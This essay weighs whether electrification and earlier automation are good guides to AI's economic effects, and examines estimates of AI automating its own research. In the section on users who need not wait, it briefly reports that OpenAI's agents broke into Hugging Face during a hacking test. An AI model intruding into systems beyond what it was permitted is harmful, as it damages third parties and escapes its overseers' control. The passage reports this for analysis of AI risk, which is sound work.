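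This improvement often required a new building, and an owner whose old plant still ran had little reason to pull it down. Managers in each industry had to find good layouts by trial and error and change how they hired and trained people, because workers in the new factories had more freedom to organise their work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing picked up sharply after the First World War, and they link this to the new kind of factory. Electricity had spread slowly, and this pickup came nearly forty years after the first power stations opened.

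In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) warned that the analogy between electricity and computers has many limitations if taken very literally. By Bartha's test, the analogy carries over to AI only if most of AI's benefits depend on reorganising work and reorganising work stays slow.

### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that both are true in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, and both of these from the spread of products into use. Narayanan's slides for a talk with the same title split that last step in two. Each of the four stages has a rough counterpart in electrification:

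| Stage | In electrification | In AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The dynamo | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Motors for particular machines | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Owners replace a steam engine with a motor | People make simple apps with AI | People have to learn new habits and avoid new risks |
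| Adaptation | Owners rebuild their factories | Software tailored to each user | Companies, laws and social norms have to change |

Tests of AI ability measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but as Narayanan points out in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Safety concerns slow the later stages most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that helps institutions make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant might reoffend. Most of these systems still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to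 infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Some AI also has to learn from the real world, which limits how fast developers can improve it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played chess against itself and became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: as they drive better, they can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. Developers needed more than twenty years for this because they couldn't let the cars learn from millions of crashes. Much of the knowledge that an AI system would need inside a company has never been written down, so developers may have to repeat the process at each firm.

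Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AI will have large economic effects, but that these will take decades. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that anything on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal, Narayanan agreed that people should take AI seriously as a transformative technology. He and Kapoor call AI normal because they expect society to absorb it as it absorbed earlier transformative technologies.

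The argument also doesn't require AI to stop improving. Interest in it rose in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that some of these new readers may have misunderstood it. They said that disappointing models should not make anyone more sympathetic to the thesis, and that a breakthrough should not count against it. If they are right, the steep rise in AI's test scores since then is not evidence against the thesis, which should be judged by how people and firms use AI.

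### What electricity needed and AI may not

Electricity companies had to build power stations and lay cables before a factory could run a motor. AI reached people through phones, computers and networks they already had. People can give it instructions in plain language, so they need less training. A capable enough AI system could also do some of the work of reorganising a company, whereas people had to redesign factories for electric motors themselves.

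*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong precedents. It compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which all spread within years. These are good precedents for how fast people take up a product but weaker ones for how fast companies reorganise, since anyone can start using a search engine without their employer's approval or any change to how the company works. The reply more or less accepts this, and says Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects that the slowness of institutions reveals very little about how deep the change will eventually go.

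*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace. It also argues from ease of use. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to install it and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type it into ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

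If these figures are even roughly right, they count against the claim that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The institutions were as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but their staff used AI without going through them. Still, a doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot keeps the same room, schedule and forms, much as the factories David describes replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

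It is harder to say whether AI could also remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the intellectual and bureaucratic work of refitting factories, and expects a superintelligence to get officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles are outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm from the delay. A more intelligent adviser could write a better modernisation plan, but a shortage of plans is probably not the main problem.

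Part of reorganising a company is technical, such as moving records, writing software and working out who does what, and AI can already help with that. The rest is getting people to agree on whose job goes, who pays and who is liable when something breaks. AI can help much less with this while people are still able to refuse. New companies can avoid some of it, just as the owner of a new factory could install electric drive without tearing anything down. If firms built around AI take customers from older ones, the economy could adapt faster than its existing companies do. New factories offered the same advantage, though, and electrification still took decades.

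In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if people build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the view of AI as normal technology will have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't happen, because such a system would have to learn from long contact with the real world. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides therefore accept electricity as a precedent for AI that people have to fit into their organisations, but they disagree about how long AI will be of that kind.

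### Many users and little extra output

Sam Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026.

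New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve like the one for test scores, with the odds of use growing at a steady rate. Electric motors went from just under 5 per cent of factory power to 50 per cent in about twenty years, so their odds grew by about 16 per cent a year. The odds that an American firm uses AI grew at a rate of about 46 per cent a year. If that rate continued, half of all firms would use AI by the end of 2029. On this rough calculation, AI would spread much faster than the electric motor did, but it would still take years.

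Two rounded figures eight months apart can't support much more than that. They also make AI's spread look greater than it is in a comparison with electricity, because they measure a shallower kind of adoption. David's figure is the share of factory power that came from electric motors, whereas a firm counts as an AI user in the Census survey even if it uses AI for very little.

The depth of use explains most of the gap between user numbers and productivity. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Only 20 per cent had used personal computers three years after those reached the mass market. But most people used AI so rarely that it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay says translates into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each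 of those gains is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate treats an hour of work with AI as about 25 per cent more productive:

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours worked with AI × extra output in those hours

The number of users doesn't appear in this formula. A company where everyone asks a chatbot one question a day has 100 per cent adoption but has changed almost nothing. The share of hours is probably much higher now than in 2024, since agents can work on long tasks that chatbots then could not do.

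The AI Futures Project objects that the time people spend using a technology is a bad measure of its importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Several news outlets suspected that this had happened in April 2025, but the US government denied it. The objection is reasonable for single decisions, but it does less to explain how AI would raise the output of a hospital or a building firm, where people spend most of their hours on other work.

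Large companies show a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profit is an imperfect guide, because firms may have to pass savings on to customers when their whole industry saves money. But if the new agents had brought large gains, the first firms to adopt them should have kept some of those gains as profit for a while.

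Software ought to be where AI helps most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The first part of that gap is what one would expect if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it makes up a fraction *c* of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

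1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8)

which comes to 1.3 when *c* is about 0.36. The other 64 per cent would be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. On these numbers, even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. The 180 per cent is an upper figure, and more code isn't the same as faster coding, so this is just an illustration. The flat downloads are a separate problem, since faster testing won't give people more time to try new apps.

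This resembles America in 1900, when the new technology was easy to see but barely showed up in the statistics. In his essay on AI risk, the journalist Derek Thompson also found the wider economy behaving normally, with average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. This doesn't favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view over that of *AI 2027*, because *AI 2027* also expects gradual diffusion before strong AGI. Weak productivity figures also can't show that the final effect will be small, since electricity's effect on productivity stayed small for twenty years after 1900 and then became large. A jump in output at ordinary firms that had not reorganised would be better evidence against the normal view, because on David's account that shouldn't happen.

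### Users who need not wait

Average adoption across the economy may matter less if a few users can do a great deal on their own. The AI Futures Project says its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are the clearest case because they face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone else, and can use a new model in their own research without approval from a body like a hospital board.

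Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so the speed of development matters less. This became harder to accept in August 2026, when METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Nobody had sold those agents to a customer or fitted them into a business. If a test counts as deployment, then deployment begins inside the laboratory, before any of the slow stages in the table.

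Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber policy at Oxford, criticised the historical comparison more broadly in October 2026. According to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she thinks analogies with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet give people a false sense of security, because AI differs in speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and accountability. The article does not give her reasons for each difference. The figures above support her on speed and scale for individual users, but not yet for the output of firms. Economic impact is the weakest of the five differences, since AI's measured effect is still far smaller than electricity's became.

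Her point about accountability is stronger. She told journalists that governments can't see much of what companies are building, especially unreleased models, and lack the technical staff to oversee it. She also said that the United States had nearly boarded a ship in a confrontation with China because of an intelligence report that turned out to be fabricated by AI. The article cites no other source for this. If it is accurate, officials relied on unreliable AI in just the sort of setting where the example of the sepsis tool should have made them cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so their thesis offers no reassurance about such cases.

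It is less clear that the Industrial Revolution should reassure anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention its harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and expect AI to bring similar troubles. People who find the comparison comforting are probably thinking of how the Industrial Revolution ended.

### Restricting AI or preparing for it

If AI spreads slowly, governments have time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on this. They want governments to aim for resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering quickly. They reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on publishing models for anyone to download. They argue that the methods are already widely known and that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that restrictions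 would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, and they compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

Many of their recommendations, including better reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems, would help whichever view of AI is right. But they also favour open models and more competition, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

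Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their account of jobs but not of risk. He thought that AI's unexpected abilities could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), conceding that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, not on the history of electricity. In computer security, they point to programs that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they became mainly tools of defence. Restrictions might work for only a few months before other developers caught up.

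Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory weakens this reply. The defenders they worry about most are schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which take the longest to adopt new technology. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to approve the software that would protect it. If adaptation is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a few months' delay could be worth more than they allow, provided defenders use the time. They do accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. They also admit that the US federal government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

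Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly kept to their original view of the speed of economic change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November announcement of a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. But they now give more attention to AI that improves AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would apply even if AI began to improve itself, although they thought they were more likely to be wrong in that case. The new organisation will study the prospects for self-improving AI directly. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improving AI as his example. He still denied that anything a company might achieve in the laboratory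 would suddenly put everyone out of work.

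## What earlier technologies left for people to do

Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI leads to a deeper objection to every comparison with earlier technology. The electric motor replaced muscle, but people still decided what the factory would make, repaired the motor, and invented its successors. People also did the thinking for the steam engine, the loom and the computer. Human labour therefore stayed in demand, and technology never advanced faster than people could think of improvements. If a machine can do the thinking too, the link between new machines and new work for people is gone, which by Bartha's test would be a critical disanalogy.

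The objection applies only once AI leaves people no essential thinking to do. By late 2026 AI companies had not reached that point even in their own laboratories, so the precedents could hold for the present even if they fail later.

### Why automation used to create work

According to the economist James Bessen, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Yet America had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and weavers still had to do the remaining 2 per cent of the work on every yard.

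As with software releases, the part of a job that machines can't do limits the gain. If machines take over a fraction *a* of the job at almost no cost, a worker who spends the whole day on the rest can produce 1 / (1 − *a*) times as much as before. That is ten times as much when machines do 90 per cent of the job, and a hundred times as much when they do 99 per cent. The last human task becomes extremely valuable because the job can't be finished without it. At 100 per cent the formula breaks down, since the worker no longer adds anything that the machine couldn't. Pay could therefore rise until machines can do almost the whole job, then collapse when they can do all of it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models a version of this in which wages can keep rising as long as harder tasks remain for people, but collapse if machines eventually do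 everything.

In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief expected human labour to lose its importance in production just as farm horses had when tractors arrived, first gradually and then completely.

New technology at first increased the demand for horses. Railways took over long-distance haulage, but horses still carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Then engines took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1960 only about three million animals remained. An economist in 1900 could have cited sixty years of evidence that machines create work for horses, so the two centuries in which machines created work for people don't guarantee that they will keep doing so.

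### What economists reply

One reply is that people will keep a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in one day a rack of chips can either do $10,000 worth of drug research or write 100 legal letters. Each letter then costs $100 in lost research. A person who writes five letters a day can charge up to $500 a day, although the chips are 20 times as fast. The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in 2024, and it is correct as long as chips are scarce and have more valuable uses.

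Under the theory, people can always find work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that Britain's horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but it was too low to pay for their feed. If the price of AI-written letters fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues expect for computing tasks in general, the most our letter-writer could charge would fall from $500 a day to about $2 in four years. AI would make many goods cheaper too, so $2 would buy more than it does now. But food and housing need land and energy, and data centre operators would be bidding for both.

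Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy where wages settle at roughly the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. That could be more than people earn today, but as computing power grows, almost all income goes to its owners.

Other economists point to work that is hard to automate, such as plumbing, nursing or calming an angry customer. Much of this work depends on knowledge that people can't put into words, so programmers couldn't write it into software. But lists of such work have dated badly. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be hard for computers to learn, and six years later Google announced cars that did it. A reliable taxi service took much longer, so the economists were right that the task was hard, but less right about how long it would stay out of reach. Even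 if plumbing does resist automation for decades, plumbers' pay may fall because people who lose office jobs will train as plumbers.

Some customers also want a person to do the work. Computers play better chess than any person, yet people still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen. A similar preference has helped horses. America has about twice as many as in 1960 and keeps most of them for riding, racing and company. This demand could grow as everything else gets cheaper, but it would be hard to build a whole labour market on it. Chess supports only a few hundred professionals, and customers in such an economy would need an income, most likely from owning AI.

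Ownership is also the weakest point in Leontief's comparison of workers to horses. Unlike horses, people can buy shares in the companies whose machines replace them, and can vote to tax those companies. Losing their wages need not ruin people who can do both, but they would then depend on property and politics for what they used to earn by working.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. This implies about 0.6 per cent fewer hours of work, a far smaller loss than horses suffered when engines replaced them.

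The clearest sign of a larger effect comes from workers in their early twenties. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have tracked them in the records of a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The first version of the study, a year earlier, found a gap of 13 per cent. Older workers in the same kinds of job saw no similar fall.

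Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Sceptics note that hiring in these jobs began to weaken in 2022, when interest rates rose sharply and technology firms ended their pandemic hiring spree. A change in American tax law that year also made software development more expensive. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, and few firms could have reorganised around it within months. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which linked surveys of workers in exposed jobs to official records, found no measurable effect of AI on their hours or earnings.

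The Stanford team partly addressed this in the first version by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month, so a shock that hit the whole firm equally could not explain the gap. The pattern also held when they left out technology companies. These checks address the hiring spree well but interest rates less well, because a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring beginners first, perhaps most readily in office jobs. The gap has widened since then, when the effects of the 2022 shocks should have been fading, which suggests that AI is at least part of the cause.

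Even if AI is responsible, the gap doesn't show whether AI will replace people as engines replaced horses. Beginners do much of the routine work that AI now does well, while experienced staff check it and decide what to do with it. Automation has usually worked this way, making the remaining human tasks more valuable. If experienced workers in the same jobs also began to do worse, the change would no longer fit that pattern. Firms may also have too few experienced staff in ten years because they stopped training beginners.

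### A research workforce that improves itself

People have always had to invent new machines as well as run the existing ones. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would end that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely how this would happen. Its coauthors include academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

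Chan and colleagues start by estimating how many artificial researchers a company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens each when they worked on research problems for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of two million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's AI.

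Whether progress then speeds up depends on a contest between a growing workforce and harder problems. Let *S* be the level of the software and *R* all the research done so far. If each doubling of *R* doubles *S* a total of *r* times, then

*S* = *R*^*r*

Suppose that AI does all the research, so the amount done each month is proportional to *S*. To double *S* again, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But the workforce is now twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes

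2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. At an *r* of 1.5 this is about 0.79. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is lower, progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues estimate that better software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If full automation began from that pace, the formula would give these results:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software by then |
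|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 37 | About a millionfold |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 20 | About a thousandfold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 14 | About 130-fold |

At the low values of *r*, the explosion is slower and requires much more software progress, a millionfold improvement without reaching a limit.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model, in which *r* is *λ*/*β*. Here *λ* measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time, and *β* measures how quickly good ideas run out. Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last, which matches the simpler formula when *λ* is 1. Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research and get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. After about 17 months progress is ten times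 as fast, so a year's progress at today's rate would take five weeks.

A *λ* of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work, and Chan and colleagues themselves list this duplication among the obstacles. With the same *r* and a *λ* of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast, so the odd value affects the date more than the conclusion.

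The uncertainty about *r* is more serious. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and one extends from 0.38 to 2.7. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may overestimate *r* by including progress that came from more chips. The true value could also be higher than estimated, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

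### Four kinds of friction

Diminishing returns, which *r* measures, are only one obstacle. Chan and colleagues describe three more that the calculation leaves out.

Research needs computing power and data as well as researchers. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but some of the best ideas prove useful only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power and small gains when there is little. Data is less of a problem in coding and mathematics, where a model can check its own attempts, than in biology, where getting results means waiting for cells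 to grow.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and the rest of the research would have to wait for people to do them, just as cloth production had to wait for weavers. Other work takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, and by Chan and colleagues' numbers, the third doubling would already take less than that, at 2.6 months. Companies could keep improving one model instead of training a new one each time, but it is unclear how much this would help.

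Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why this delay matters so much. He calls the time to go once round the loop the "generation time". In the simplest equations, the level of software reaches infinity on a particular date, but that can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, the level at any given date is finite, however large the improvements are. Growth could still be very fast. An AI that doubled its abilities in the first month, quadrupled them in the second and improved them 16-fold in the third would be 128 times as capable after three months. Ord also points out that many of these models describe a growing supply of labour, not growing intelligence, and twenty million copies of a mediocre researcher may not add up to one very good one.

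For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading companies. The interviewers had invited 182 researchers and looked for people who had worked on related topics, so the sample probably overstates how worried the field was.

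### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own work. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines without measuring their value. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had explained in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, an engineer's productivity might not double, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

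Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one regular test, it has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In a more open project, agents looked for ways for a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent of it, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

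Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic calls research taste an area of human advantage "for now", but has some early evidence that the advantage is shrinking. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various models what they would have done next. Claude's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, and the judge was another copy of Claude, the increase is more informative than either percentage.

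Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any area that Anthropic measured.

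OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

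When AI speeds up everything around it, human work can become the bottleneck. At Anthropic, human code review is now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become important bottlenecks. This is the same effect as the weavers' 2 per cent, and it explains how a company can produce eight times as much code without progressing nearly eight times as fast.

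Estimates differ on how much a gain in staff output speeds up overall progress. In a March poll of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output from Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimated that about a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough, but doubted that staff were four times as productive. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

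### A loop that does not yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether these gains were large enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers. The first is how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1, because each has roughly tripled every year. The second is how much a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rises as software improves, which is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third, *x*, is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if

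1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1

so *x* has to be more than about 0.15. In other words, each extra point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If staff have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A true doubling would mean only about 4 per cent per point.

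The threshold is just as uncertain. If we replace the first number with an *r* of 1.5, from the middle of Chan and colleagues' range, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 10, barely above the 9 per cent implied by Anthropic's poll. This is only a rough check, because the two papers measure research input differently. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each point is worth more than it used to be. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks is consistent with this, since its researchers attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

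A self-sustaining loop might also run for only a short time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half, and the spurt would end because no further savings were possible. Or the loop could improve AI mainly at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as coding and mathematics, and do much less for messier work. In that case AI could take over AI research while most people still had jobs, and earlier technologies would stop being a good guide to the future of invention well before they stopped being a good guide to the future of labour.

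### When chips began to design chips

Engineers have used computer chips to design new chips for decades. They drew the first commercial microprocessor, with its 2,300 transistors, largely by hand in the early 1970s. A modern chip has tens of billions, and nobody could lay it out without software that runs on earlier chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies probably have some kind of feedback loop. If so, the loop in AI may be ordinary too.

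The history of chips shows that a feedback loop can have excellent returns without producing runaway growth. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, some 21 times in all. Research effort grew about 18-fold, according to Bloom and colleagues, which is just over four doublings. Chips therefore improved by about five doublings for each doubling of research effort, compared with the 1.2 to 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill estimate for AI software. Yet the pace of improvement stayed steady. Better design tools made engineers more productive, but the industry still had to keep hiring more of them to maintain that pace.

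For Chan and colleagues, the difference is how much of the work the product does. A faster chip could check a layout more quickly, but people still had to invent new kinds of transistor and decide which design to build. AI that could do both would remove the need to keep hiring people, in chip design as well as in software. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec modelled this in the 1980s and 1990s, with artificial researchers speeding up the improvement of the chips they ran on. If returns stayed as high as in the past, this loop could be very powerful, but each cycle would have to wait for somebody to build and equip a factory.
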